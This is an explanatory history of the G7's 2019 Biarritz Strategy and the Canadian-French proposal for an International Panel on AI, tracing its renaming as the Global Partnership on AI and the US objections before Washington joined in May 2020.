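# The G7 Biarritz Strategy of 2019 and the proposed International Panel on AI

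## The Canadian and French proposal for an AI panel, 2018 to May 2019

The G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019) is a political text of eight paragraphs on the internet, data and artificial intelligence (AI). The leaders of the G7, Australia, Chile, India and South Africa adopted it on 26 August 2019, the last day of the G7 summit at Biarritz in south-west France. Only the last two paragraphs deal with AI, and in one sentence of these the leaders "acknowledge" the Global Partnership on AI, which they describe as an initiative of Canada and France.

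In June 2018 Canada and France began trying to set up an international body of AI experts, which from December 2018 they called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI). In May 2019 they announced that its formal launch would take place at Biarritz. The G7 leaders did not name the panel or say that they supported it in the strategy, though commentators often cite the strategy as the G7's endorsement. The United Nations now has its own 40-member scientific panel, which it describes as the first global scientific body to deal only with AI.

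### The G7, the IPCC and the OECD

The G7 is an informal group of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also taking part. The country holding the annual presidency sets the agenda. Canada held it in 2018, France in 2019 and the United States in 2020. Before a summit, the leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate the texts. These texts are political commitments rather than law, so no court can enforce them. Pressure to keep them comes from other governments and outside scrutiny. For example, the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto tracked what members had done about their promises in its *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020), including the leaders' commitment to keep exploring ways to share AI research results and good practice.

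The model for the Canadian and French plan, at least in French speeches, was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC; GIEC in French). The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988 to inform governments about the science of climate change, and by its own count it has 195 member countries. It assesses literature that others have published (IPCC, 2024) and does no research of its own. Under the principles it approved in Vienna (IPCC, 1998), its reports should be neutral on policy but may cover facts relevant to a particular policy.

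The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly advanced economies, was also working on AI during these months. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) set out five principles and five recommendations to governments, but did not create a panel. The principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The recommendations cover matters such as research spending and preparing workers for change. An informal group of more than 50 experts did the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019, and the OECD's ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019.

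The Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD expects adhering countries to do their best to carry it out. All 36 OECD members at the time signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, as the OECD (2019) announced the same day. Agence Europe, in *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019), noted that the United States was among the signatories and China was not. The OECD revised the text in 2023 and 2024, largely to take account of generative AI.

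### From study group to panel

Canada and France made their proposal public on 7 June 2018, just before Canada hosted that year's G7 summit. In the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, Navdeep Bains, the Canadian innovation minister, and Frédérique Vidal, the French research minister, set out a vision of "human-centric" AI, meaning AI that serves people's well-being and respects human rights. To pursue it, they called for an international study group that could become a global reference point for research results and good practice. The group would include government experts and recognised experts from science, industry and civil society, supported by a small permanent structure.

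The ministers wrote that the group "must be able to work independently" but did not explain whom it should be independent of. They can hardly have meant complete independence from governments, since the group was to include government experts. They left its scope, governance and practical arrangements to a task force, which was to report by the end of the year and share its results with the G7.

President Emmanuel Macron introduced the comparison with climate science, which the June statement had not mentioned, on 12 November 2018. He was addressing the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting, at UNESCO in Paris. Macron (2018), in *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, promised to use France's coming G7 presidency to create "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC for artificial intelligence". He wanted it to have a large scope, with the OECD helping on innovation and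 UNESCO on ethics, and argued that an IPCC for AI would not be genuine without ethical reflection. As described, this brief is wider than that of the IPCC, which covers scientific, technical and socio-economic information.

The panel got its name less than four weeks later, on 6 December 2018, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and Mounir Mahjoubi, the French secretary of state for digital affairs, announced plans for the IPAI at a one-day event in Montréal, as McIntyre (2018) reported in *Canada and France plan an international panel for ethical AI*. The G7 partners had selected the event's roughly 150 participants, according to the Government of Canada's *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. ("Multistakeholder" means that companies, researchers and civil society take part as well as governments.)

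In the mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the two governments gave the panel the mission of supporting and guiding the responsible adoption of AI. It would write reports and assessments "at the request of its members", set up working groups, and follow the work of the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations to find gaps. It would also convene international AI initiatives, a task the June statement had not spelled out. The mandate dropped the earlier phrase about working independently. Members' requests would determine the subjects of the reports, but the mandate does not define "member", so it is unclear whether companies and scientists could have requested a report or only states.

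The governments also gave eight themes "for illustrative purposes". They covered data access, privacy, trust, adoption, the future of work, law, human rights and the public good. Neither the safety of AI systems nor their military use had its own theme, though the perspectives the panel was to consider included "geopolitical developments".

### The drafts of May 2019

On 16 May 2019 Bains and Cédric O, who had taken over from Mahjoubi, released two drafts for discussion. One was the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone joining the panel's work would commit to ten shared values:

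- a human-centric and ethical approach to AI, grounded in human rights
- a multistakeholder approach
- innovation, growth and well-being
- sustainable development, in line with the UN's 2030 Agenda
- diversity and inclusion
- transparency and openness of AI systems
- trust and accountability
- democratic values, processes and institutions
- narrower digital divides
- international scientific collaboration

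The drafters conceded that some of these might be in tension, and they left participants to set their own priorities "as appropriate". This would have made it hard to show that a participant had broken the declaration. They also provided for a review of the declaration and the panel's governance within three years of the launch.

Much of the list overlaps with the OECD principles of the following week, especially on human rights, transparency and accountability, but the two differ in places. The OECD gave a whole principle to the robustness, security and safety of AI systems. The closest the Canadian and French draft comes is a mention of digital security under accountability. The draft also included the free market and the freedom of the press among the democratic values that participants should protect. The two sponsors' copies differed slightly. In the Canadian one, participants would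 encourage investment in open datasets, open models and open source software "wherever possible", a qualification missing from the French government's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*.

The other draft, the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), described the panel's organisation in one page. A high-level meeting would give strategic direction once a year. A steering committee of representatives from states, industry, science and civil society would meet two or three times a year and oversee the panel together with the participating countries. Working groups would cover subjects such as governance, innovation and development, and a secretariat would handle administration and relations with other international bodies. A yearly conference, the Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary, would provide the expertise, carry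 out the work plan and produce a report.

The Canadian copy describes this secretariat as "independent". The French government's English version, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, and its French version, *Groupe international d'experts en intelligence artificielle*, omit the word. The difference may reflect a real disagreement or only a late edit. In June 2018 the ministers had wanted the experts to be independent, whereas the Canadian copy applies the word to the administrative office. In August 2019 the *Nature* editorial *International AI ethics panel must be independent* urged governments to support the group and shield it from undue influence.

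In the most important clause on the sheet, participating countries would "commit to consider and advance the observations and conclusions of IPAI". The French version uses the verbs *prendre en compte* (take into account) and *soutenir* (support). In both languages, countries would have promised to do more than read the panel's work, but not to carry out its recommendations.

### How close was this to an IPCC for AI?

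The IPAI would have chosen its questions in a fairly similar way to the IPCC. Under the procedures that the IPCC (1999) adopted in San José and amended several times up to 2011, a scoping meeting drafts the outline of a report. Governments, participating organisations and the IPCC's elected officers nominate people for that meeting. The member governments then decide in plenary session whether to prepare the report, and they settle its scope, timetable and budget. Governments would also have had strong influence over the IPAI, through their requests and probably through the high-level meeting. But they would have shared the steering committee with industry and civil society, while the IPCC plenary consists of government representatives.

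The plans gave the least detail about who would write the panel's reports. At the IPCC, governments and organisations nominate experts, and the elected officers of each working group select lead authors from these nominees or from other experts whose publications they know. The officers must aim for a range of scientific views and regions and a balance of men and women. The first draft goes to expert reviewers, normally for eight weeks, and a revised draft goes to both governments and experts for at least eight more. Review editors check that the authors address the comments.

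The IPAI would have had only the yearly plenary, with participants from several disciplines and sectors. The two governments did not specify who would choose the experts, what evidence the experts should use or who would review their drafts. A conference that meets once a year cannot write a long assessment during its sessions, so the working groups would presumably have done the drafting. People from AI companies could have taken part in the drafting as industry representatives, whereas IPCC authors do not represent a sector.

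The widest gap is in how reports are approved. Government delegates go through each IPCC Summary for Policymakers line by line and must agree on the wording, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*. The long underlying chapters are endorsed without discussion of every line. If consensus is impossible, IPCC rules require an explanation of the differing views and, on request, a record of them. The IPCC (2024) describes endorsement as a dialogue between the governments that will use a report and the scientists who write it, and says that it underpins the report's authority.

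The organisation sheet does not include line-by-line approval by governments. The IPAI would "adopt" its reports, but the sheet does not specify which of its bodies would do so. If it was to be the experts, governments were promising in advance to promote conclusions whose wording they would never have negotiated. Line-by-line approval has drawbacks, since it is slow, which is awkward for a yearly report on a fast-moving technology, and it gives every government the chance to soften sentences it dislikes. But a government can much more easily disown a text it has not agreed to. Governments also had to make the pledge before seeing any report, which is a lot to ask of a government that doubts whether the panel should exist.

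### The digital ministers' meeting of 15 May 2019

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 15 May, the day before the drafts, joined by Australia, Chile, India, New Zealand, the OECD, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. According to the G7's *Chair's Summary*, they discussed the panel's objectives and how to achieve them. The summary also gave the first public count of willing countries, reporting that France and Canada had received expressions of interest from Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the European Union.

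With the two sponsors added, the list includes every G7 member except the United States. Australia and Chile, which also attended the meeting, are not on it either. A week later the United States signed the OECD Recommendation, which the participants in Paris had already welcomed, so its absence from the list cannot have come from a refusal to sign any international text on AI. The countries that expressed interest were not obliged to join. The sponsors had yet to discuss the panel's design with them, and the French presidency planned to keep the subject on the sherpas' agenda until the summit.

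Bains and O were more definite the next day. *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), the Government of Canada news release that accompanied the drafts, states that the panel "will be formally launched later this year at the Biarritz Summit", which was then a hundred days away. O also announced a Global Forum on AI for Humanity, in Paris on 29 and 30 October, where experts would help identify priorities for the panel's work.

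## What the leaders agreed at Biarritz in August 2019

The leaders at Biarritz only acknowledged the proposal, under its new name, the Global Partnership on AI, and required nobody to join it. Bains and O had announced that it would launch at Biarritz, but it did not.

### A summit without a long communiqué

In June 2018 President Donald Trump refused to sign the communiqué of the G7 summit at Charlevoix, in Quebec. Macron wanted to avoid a repeat, according to Hansens in *A final declaration developed in an innovative way*. At Biarritz he began with a blank sheet instead of the sherpas' usual draft, and the leaders spent more than an hour of the last afternoon writing a one-page declaration, with their sherpas beside them. He also proposed separate statements on particular themes, so that disagreement over one need not block the others.

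The Biarritz Strategy was one of these thematic texts. The provisional programme in the French G7 Presidency's *Press Kit* (2019) scheduled a working lunch on digital transformation for 13:00 on 26 August, followed by the closing session at 14:45. The lunch was probably too short for the leaders to draft eight carefully worded paragraphs, so the sherpas presumably negotiated most of the strategy beforehand, as usual.

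The leaders of Australia, Chile, India and South Africa attended the lunch and joined the strategy, and the OECD's Secretary-General also took part. France had invited the four countries partly so that they would back its initiatives on fundamental freedoms in the digital world. India and New Zealand were the two countries outside the G7 that had shown interest in the AI panel in May, but only India joined the strategy.

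The press kit shows that French expectations had already fallen. It lists the AI expert group among the initiatives that France was supporting during its presidency, separately from the "planned G7 deliverables", such as a partnership on gender equality and a charter on biodiversity. The French G7 Presidency still compared the group to the IPCC and wanted its experts to be independent, but now wrote only that it "suggests creating" such a group, without mentioning a launch.

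### The text in outline

Most of the G7 strategy is about the internet. The leaders describe its benefits and the harm online abuse does, especially to women, minorities and vulnerable users. They commit to freedom of opinion and expression, promise to defend their democracies against foreign interference, and address terrorist and other illegal content. The sixth paragraph concerns "data free flow with trust", the idea that data should cross borders freely while the law protects privacy and security. In the same paragraph, the leaders agree on the need to address security weaknesses in 5G mobile networks and their supply chains.

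In paragraph 7, the leaders describe AI but make no commitments. They write that it can set off "an unprecedented cycle of innovation and growth" and help to meet the UN's 2030 development goals, but that it may also have uneven effects on the economy, privacy and data protection, as well as implications for democracy. Everything they agreed about working together on AI is in the five sentences of paragraph 8.

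The G7 had gone into more detail a year earlier. In the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, from the 2018 summit, the leaders made twelve commitments on research funding, retraining, safety, liability, possible misuse and trade practices such as forced technology transfer. They did not mention the study group that Canada and France had proposed two days before. The sentence at Biarritz was therefore a step forward for the sponsors, who now had their proposal in a text that all the G7 leaders had adopted.

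### How strong are the verbs?

Diplomats choose verbs with care, so the table compares those in the strategy, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. The order is partly a matter of judgement. The last two verbs promise action, while the others express only degrees of attention or approval. The French version, the G7's *Stratégie de Biarritz pour une transformation numérique ouverte, libre et sûre* (2019), provides a check on the English.

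| English | French | What the leaders apply it to |
|---|---|---|
| "were informed" | *avons été informés* | Views on a charter for the internet |
| "take note of" | *prenons note* | The G7's Rapid Response Mechanism against foreign interference |
| "acknowledge" | *prenons note* | The Global Partnership on AI and "other related initiatives" |
| "recognize" | *reconnaissons* | The Italian and Canadian presidencies' work on AI |
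| "welcome" | *nous nous réjouissons* | The OECD's willingness to support the leaders' work on AI |
| "will continue to explore ways" | *continuerons d'étudier les possibilités* | Sharing research results and bringing AI initiatives together |
| "will cooperate to encourage" | *coopérerons pour encourager* | Making different countries' data rules work together |

The leaders use "recognize" for facts and for past work. In paragraph 7 they recognize that AI is changing societies, and in paragraph 8 they use the word as a courtesy to Italy and Canada, which held the presidency in 2017 and 2018.

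"Acknowledge" appears twice in paragraph 8. The leaders first acknowledge a need "to support and guide the responsible development of AI", where the French text has *sommes conscients* (are aware). The word "support" appears again when they welcome the OECD's willingness to support their work. They do not write anywhere that they support the Partnership.

The leaders used "acknowledge" a second time for the Partnership itself, which they called "an initiative proposed by Canada and France". This wording left ownership with the two sponsors. The leaders also avoided singling out the Partnership by adding "as well as other related initiatives" without naming any.

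The French text uses *prenons note*, the ordinary phrase for "take note", for the Partnership. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"*, a draft decision of 2001, describes the English terms as neutral, expressing neither approval nor disapproval. The G7 is not bound by UN usage, and an English reader may find "acknowledge" a little warmer than "take note". But the French text uses the same phrase for the Partnership and the Rapid Response Mechanism, so any extra warmth is missing from the language of one of the two sponsors. The phrase was not a snub either, since the mechanism was the G7's own.

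The press kit had also promoted two French digital projects that fared worse: a charter for a free and safe internet and a partnership for information and democracy. The leaders wrote only that they "were informed" about views on the charter and progress on the partnership.

The leaders used "welcome", the only clearly approving verb in paragraph 8, for the OECD. The same sentence mentions the OECD AI Recommendation, which every G7 country had already signed, so the wording required no new concession.

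The only promise in the paragraph is to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI". A government can keep that promise without finding any. Juricevic (2000), in *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, defined a summit commitment as a collective promise of future action towards an identified target, and in the coding manual for that work gave "We will continue to…" as an example of a commitment that maintains the status quo.

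*2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Interim Report* (Byrd and Hsieh, 2020), by University of Toronto researchers who track G7 promises, counts 71 commitments from the summit. Number 71 is the strategy's sentence about exploring. The sentence on the Partnership comes straight after it, so the researchers evidently did not count that one as a commitment.

The leaders acknowledge the Partnership "in that regard", which links it to the exploring they promised in the previous sentence. That link gave the sponsors something to build on. On the most generous reading, the leaders were pointing to the Partnership as one possible way of doing the work. They did not agree on any money, members, secretariat or launch date.

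### What survived from the May draft

Paragraph 8 largely reuses earlier Canadian and French wording. Under the two countries' draft declaration of May 2019, published by the Government of Canada, participants would have made the panel a global reference point for "understanding and sharing" multidisciplinary research results on AI issues and best practices, "as well as convening international artificial intelligence initiatives". The leaders at Biarritz wrote of ways to "understand and share" the same results, added "on a regular basis", and replaced "convening" with "bringing together".

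The phrase "to understand and share […] as well as bringing together" mixes two verb forms because the drafters reused wording from May and changed only the first two verbs. Part of that wording had appeared earlier, in the Government of Canada's joint statement with France of June 2018, which described the study group as "understanding and sharing research results on artificial intelligence issues and best practices".

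The leaders kept the tasks proposed for the panel, except for monitoring other AI work to find gaps, but dropped the panel itself. In May the plan was for participants to work through the panel, whereas the August text calls the work "our work", meaning that of the leaders and their governments. The leaders also left out the phrase "global point of reference", the organisation sheet's pledge to consider and advance the panel's conclusions, and any reference to a multistakeholder approach to AI.

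"Human-centric" is missing as well. It had been the sponsors' favourite description of the AI they wanted, and a reader who knows that the United States had doubts about the panel might suspect an American deletion. The history of the sentence makes this unlikely:

| Text | What the sponsors or leaders want to promote or guide | "Human-centric" in the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada-France statement, June 2018 | A vision of AI | Yes |
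| Mandate for the panel, December 2018 | Responsible adoption of AI | Yes |
| Draft declaration, 16 May 2019 | Responsible development, use and adoption of AI | Yes |
| News release, 16 May 2019 | Responsible development of AI | No |
| Biarritz Strategy, 26 August 2019 | Responsible development of AI | No |

All five sentences also list the same values: human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth. The Biarritz sentence is almost identical to the one in the Government of Canada's news release of 16 May, which the sponsors issued together with the draft declaration. The French government's *Canada and France work with international community to support the responsible use* (2019) contains the same sentence as the Canadian release, so the omission was not a slip by the Canadian press office. The sponsors had therefore dropped the phrase from this sentence three months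 before the summit, while keeping it in the list of shared values further down the release. Whoever drafted paragraph 8 probably copied the shorter version.

The United States had also accepted the phrase "human-centric AI" before. The first of the twelve commitments in the G7's 2018 text on AI, made in the name of all the leaders, was to "endeavour to promote human-centric AI and commercial adoption of AI". Trump's quarrel that year was over the communiqué. A delegation may have asked to leave the phrase out in 2019, but the wording provides no evidence of this. It matters much more that the panel was no longer the body doing the work.

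### How the sponsors described the outcome

Trudeau's office worded its statement at the end of the summit carefully. It wrote that he had "advanced a new Global Partnership on AI", which Canada and France had created and developed with other countries and the OECD (Prime Minister of Canada, 2019). "Advanced" could mean that he had proposed the Partnership or that he had moved it forward. The office wrote that leaders "agreed" on other matters, such as gender equality, but on AI it reported only that they had discussed the opportunities and that Trudeau had spoken about "human-centric approaches".

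The French government's AI coordinator, Bertrand Pailhès, went further a month later. On 26 September, he told deputies and senators on the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology that "we" had agreed at Biarritz to create "this 'GIEC of artificial intelligence'", using the French name for the IPCC (*Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, Assemblée nationale, 2019). He said it had come about notably with the support of the G7's members, and between Canada and the OECD. He explained that the new body would provide independent expertise from around the world to inform democratic debate and the direction of the technology.

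The strategy contains no agreement to create an IPCC of AI, and the words *prenons note* ("we take note") do not establish that the G7's members supported creating one. Pailhès may have been referring to talks held alongside the summit, since he mentioned an understanding between Canada and the OECD that does not appear in the text. If so, he may have been right about what the sponsors had arranged with their partners.

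By the launch in June 2020, a more exact description was in circulation. *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a notice posted by the French chamber of commerce in Singapore (FCC Singapore), says that the leaders at Biarritz "acknowledge" the Partnership that Canada and France had proposed.

### The compliance study

The G7 Research Group in Toronto also checked whether governments had kept the promise to continue exploring. Its final report covers 27 August 2019 to 1 November 2020. This period is longer than usual because the pandemic disrupted the summit that the United States was due to host at Camp David in June 2020, which was then postponed indefinitely (G7 Research Group, 2020). The group gave all seven countries and the European Union the top score of +1, for an average of 100%.

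Such a result looks like strong support for international work on AI, until one reads the scoring rule. The analysts divided the promise into four parts:

1. exploring ways to improve one's own understanding of AI
2. exploring ways to share research results
3. exploring ways to share best practices
4. taking action to support the development of international best practices

A member scored +1 for acting on at least three parts, 0 for two, and −1 for one or none. The group also gives scores as percentages, where −1 is 0%, 0 is 50% and +1 is 100%.

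A government could score 100% by paying for research on the social effects of AI, publishing the findings, and discussing good practice with one other country. Those steps cover the first three parts, and the government would not have to join any international body or act on the fourth. It could also meet the fourth part without the Partnership, because the analysts' examples of bringing initiatives together include supporting the OECD's work on AI.

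The entry on the United States lists mostly domestic measures. In September 2019 the White House brought together more than 175 leaders and experts to discuss the use of AI in government, and published a report on plans to spend nearly $1 billion on non-defence AI research in 2020. The Department of Veterans Affairs opened an AI institute in December. In February 2020 the White House said it would double non-defence AI research spending by 2022, and the Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI. The international items are a dialogue with Japan on the internet economy, a symposium with Canada in Toronto, and the Partnership, which the United States helped to launch in June 2020. In their closing assessment, the analysts gave particular weight to the joint initiatives and the Partnership.

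The United States did not need to join the Partnership to earn its score, however. The G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2020) covers actions up to 20 December 2019, when the United States was still outside. To earn +1 in that report, a member had to act on all of the first three parts, and the United States did so through the White House meeting, the research money and the dialogue with Japan. The final test is less strict and requires any three of the four parts. By the analysts' own scoring, the United States had therefore done enough for full marks five months before it agreed to join.

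The scores are some evidence of whether governments acted. Italy received −1 in the interim report after an analyst searched four websites and found no relevant action, and the average across all the summit commitments assessed at that stage was only 62%. But the analysts recorded what governments did after Biarritz without trying to establish whether the summit caused it. The White House published its research plans only 15 days after the summit, as a supplement to a budget it had already drawn up. Spending of that kind would almost certainly have gone ahead even if the leaders had not discussed AI at Biarritz.

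## Why the United States objected, and why it joined in May 2020

The United States stayed out of the Partnership for nine months after Biarritz, and its officials publicly argued against the group. They feared it would hold back AI with too many rules, and they thought the OECD was already doing the work. When the United States joined in May 2020, officials gave China as the main reason.

### The fear of heavy-handed rules

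Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer at the White House, said that the proposed group "could be too heavy-handed" and that it was "unethical to hamper and squash down the development of AI technology" until people no longer wanted to use it. The White House also called the group unnecessary bureaucracy. *WIRED* reported the American objections in January 2020, and Biometric Update summarized them in *U.S. pushes back against international AI regulation efforts*.

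The group's advice would not be binding. It could not give orders to governments or, as TNW pointed out in *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020), regulate private companies. Since a report cannot squash a technology, Parker's fear was exaggerated if taken literally.

Advice can still end up in law, and the sponsors hoped that theirs would have some effect. Under the May 2019 draft, participating countries would have promised to "consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. The French government's accompanying press release, *Le Canada et la France œuvrent aux côtés de la communauté internationale* (2019), went a little further and promised that the panel would encourage countries to coordinate their public policies on AI. Andrew Wyckoff, who then ran the OECD's science and technology directorate, wrote in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) that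 both sponsors saw the panel as a check on the "pro-market, free-wheeling" American approach. If he is right, Parker had understood the project fairly well.

Cédric O, the French digital minister, had met Parker's superior, Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer. O told *WIRED* that he sympathised with the worry about slowing American companies down, but he pointed to China as an example of the harm AI can do. TNW quotes him as saying that Western countries that did not want a Chinese model, with governments using AI to control the population, would "need to set up some rules that must be common". This is a good argument for democracies to agree among themselves, but it was less successful as reassurance, because Parker objected to rules.

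The dispute was also part of a wider disagreement over how to regulate AI. In the same month, the White House proposed principles for how American agencies should regulate AI, while the European Commission was preparing its own policy. The White House science office urged Europe and other allies to avoid "heavy handed innovation-killing models", and Kratsios encouraged the EU to use the American principles as a framework. The science office's wording is so close to Parker's that the White House probably saw the Partnership as another way European regulation might spread.

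Staying outside the panel would not have given American companies much protection from rules developed by the rest of the G7. Kay Mathiesen, who works on computer ethics at Northeastern University, made this point in *US Joins International AI Panel*, an Associated Press story carried by Manufacturing Business Technology in May 2020. Companies such as Microsoft, Google and Apple operate worldwide, so they might have had to follow those rules whether or not the United States took part. On this view, a government that feared bad rules had a reason to join and argue against them.

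### Was the OECD already doing the work?

Parker's complaint about duplication had more substance. The United States had backed the OECD AI Recommendation in May 2019. Writing on behalf of the US Commerce Department, Alexander (2019) described it in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* as "the first significant step in a global approach". The day before the Recommendation was adopted, an American speaker told the OECD that Washington thought the organisation was best at analytical research and bringing together people with different perspectives, according to a copy of the speech on the website LittleSis. Canada and France wanted their panel to do much the same.

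The OECD was also expanding its work on AI, which left little room for another "global point of reference". Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019) describes the AI Policy Observatory, an online database that the OECD was building and would open in February 2020. Its staff had surveyed 45 countries and were collecting news of policy changes and figures on investment, patents and publications. Wyckoff hoped that the OECD would eventually be able to monitor how each country handled AI and notice when one departed from international guidelines.

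Canada and France presented their panel as a complement to the OECD, with a mandate to look for gaps in other organisations' work. By November 2019 the sponsors had a more practical answer, which was to make the OECD the Partnership's secretariat. The OECD would then draw up the Partnership's agendas and work plans, and could see where the two bodies' work overlapped. *WIRED* published Parker's complaint two months later, so the offer had evidently not been enough.

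### Was the United States the only one outside?

*WIRED* reported in January 2020 that the other six G7 countries had agreed to go ahead. "There is a common consensus but for one country", O said. The six were meeting every two weeks with several other nations and hoped to launch the Partnership early that year.

Two months earlier, Koichi Akaishi, Japan's vice-minister for innovation policy, had told Science|Business that his government was not yet taking part in the negotiations because the idea was "not so clear for us at the moment". Japan might participate if it became clearer, he said. He also spoke warmly of UNESCO, which had members all over the world and was considering its own recommendations on AI. Until then, the talks had mainly involved French and Canadian officials.

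Yet Japan had been on the list of interested countries in May 2019. The three reports can all be true. Japan may have expressed interest, waited for details and then joined the talks between mid-November and January. Akaishi may also have known less than colleagues in another ministry. In either case, Wyckoff's later statement that the panel won the support of every G7 member except the United States at Biarritz is too strong, at least for Japan. Unlike Parker, who knew enough to object, Akaishi wanted to know more.

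### From panel to partnership

By the Biarritz summit the panel had become a partnership, and its name no longer resembled the IPCC's. Wyckoff, writing for Brookings, says American membership led to the change because the Trump administration "did not want any association with the IPCC and climate change".

The sponsors were still using the old name on 16 May 2019, and the leaders used the new one in the strategy of 26 August. The name had therefore changed before the United States joined in May 2020, so the new name cannot have been a concession that the sponsors made in 2020 to bring the Americans in.

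It remains possible that the United States applied pressure before the summit. After the digital ministers' meeting of May 2019, the G7 chair announced that the sherpas would continue talks on the panel until Biarritz. The American sherpa took part, and the leaders could not adopt a text that the United States refused to accept. If American negotiators disliked the word "panel", they had about three months to get it removed, and could have made its removal a condition for accepting the sentence without promising to join anything.

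Wyckoff was well placed to hear of such a demand. According to his CV for Brookings, a Washington think tank (Wyckoff 2023), he directed the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation from July 2009 to July 2023 and represented the organisation at the G7 on digital policy. His directorate also hosted the Partnership after its launch. But he was not neutral, as he wrote the article to welcome the Partnership's merger with the OECD's own AI work and to draw lessons from the Partnership's troubles.

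He was also writing five years later, and his dates are unreliable. He places the Canadian presidency of the G7 in 2017 and the French one in 2018, both a year too early. He also says the leaders at Biarritz considered the "IPAI", a name they did not use. Someone who remembered the old name as still current at the summit would naturally date the name change too late. Such mistakes do not discredit his account of the motive, which an insider would be more likely to remember.

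There is little evidence from the time that the United States objected to the panel's name. *The G7 Fails on Climate Change at Biarritz* (Warren, 2019) describes a "6+1" outcome on climate, with the United States apart from the other members, as at every summit since Trump's first. An American delegation in that position might well have disliked a name modelled on the IPCC's, but the article is about climate policy and is not evidence that anyone raised the name of an AI body. Neither Parker nor Kratsios mentioned the name in their published remarks from January and May 2020.

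French officials were still comparing the group to the IPCC a month after the summit, which makes it slightly less likely that France wanted a new name for its own reasons. But there are other explanations for the change. "Partnership" suits a body that includes companies. It also sounds less like a source of authoritative verdicts, which would have pleased anyone worried about heavy-handedness, whatever their views on climate. American pressure in the summer of 2019 is therefore plausible but unproven.

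### The ministers' meeting of 28 May 2020

Kratsios and Kelvin Droegemeier, President Trump's science adviser, led a video meeting of the G7's science and technology ministers on 28 May, which dealt mainly with the pandemic. In the G7 (2020) declaration, the ministers listed their joint plans, one of which was to "launch the Global Partnership on AI", with an initial focus that included the response to COVID-19.

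The ministers agreed that day to launch the Partnership, which started in June, although several news outlets reported that it had already started. "Launch" was still a much stronger verb than "acknowledge", which the Biarritz text had used, and this time the United States was chairing. The ministers also committed themselves to "human-centric" AI, a phrase missing from the Biarritz text.

Kratsios had prepared for this with an article in the *Wall Street Journal* the day before. In the opening, which the White House reproduced as *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), he contrasted two uses of AI in the pandemic to argue that nations faced "a stark choice". American laboratories were using it to look for treatments, and regulators had approved an AI tool that helped to detect the virus in lung scans. The Chinese Communist Party, he wrote, was reportedly using it to find and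 punish critics and to assign people colour codes that determined who could leave home.

Kratsios was also worried about Chinese companies' efforts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, FedScoop reported in *The US joined a global AI partnership for coronavirus recovery*. The companies were doing this at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency where governments and companies agree technical standards for communications, and Kratsios wanted democracies to "push back".

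The Partnership could not help by writing rival standards, because the United States had insisted that it should not set any. At most it could bring democracies closer to a common position, which they could then defend elsewhere. Kratsios made a comparison that supports this reading in Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020). In 2019 the United States and 31 other countries had met in Prague and agreed on security standards for 5G networks. These included warnings about certain foreign suppliers, which many people took to mean the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Kratsios said that both the 5G and the AI initiatives were meant to set limits on Chinese companies expanding abroad.

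### Why in May and not in January?

The argument about China predated the US decision to join the Partnership. MeriTalk (2019), a news site on government technology, reported that Kratsios used a speech in Portugal in November 2019 to urge the United States, Europe and other allies to cooperate on AI and 5G against the "authoritarian" aims of the Chinese government. O had used China as an argument for joining, but in January the White House science office was still using the same fear to argue for light regulation. It held that the best defence was for America and its partners to stay ahead in innovation.

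In February 2020, *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk et al., 2020), a report from a Georgetown University research centre, recommended that the United States lead its allies in setting rules of conduct for AI, building on the OECD principles. Nothing connects the report to the White House's decision, but it shows that joining an allied project on AI was a respectable position for people in Washington who worried about China.

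Concern about China can therefore explain why the United States wanted allies, but not why it waited until May. The pandemic accounts for some of the timing. Kratsios told Bloomberg that it had made the fears about China more urgent, and relations were getting worse that week over a Chinese security law for Hong Kong. The pandemic also gave the Partnership a first task that few people could oppose, since helping to find drugs and improve diagnosis looked nothing like regulating American companies. As the G7's chair, the United States could also present the launch as its own achievement, which would have been hard if it had stayed out of the Partnership.

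Kratsios told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Manufacturing Business Technology, that changes to the group's scope had also helped to bring the Americans in. Their negotiators had insisted that it "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body", which directly answered Parker's first complaint. The change is harder to find in the Partnership's organisation. The May 2020 plan kept the committees and four working groups that officials had described in November 2019, and added work on the pandemic. The Americans presumably obtained a narrower understanding of what those groups were for.

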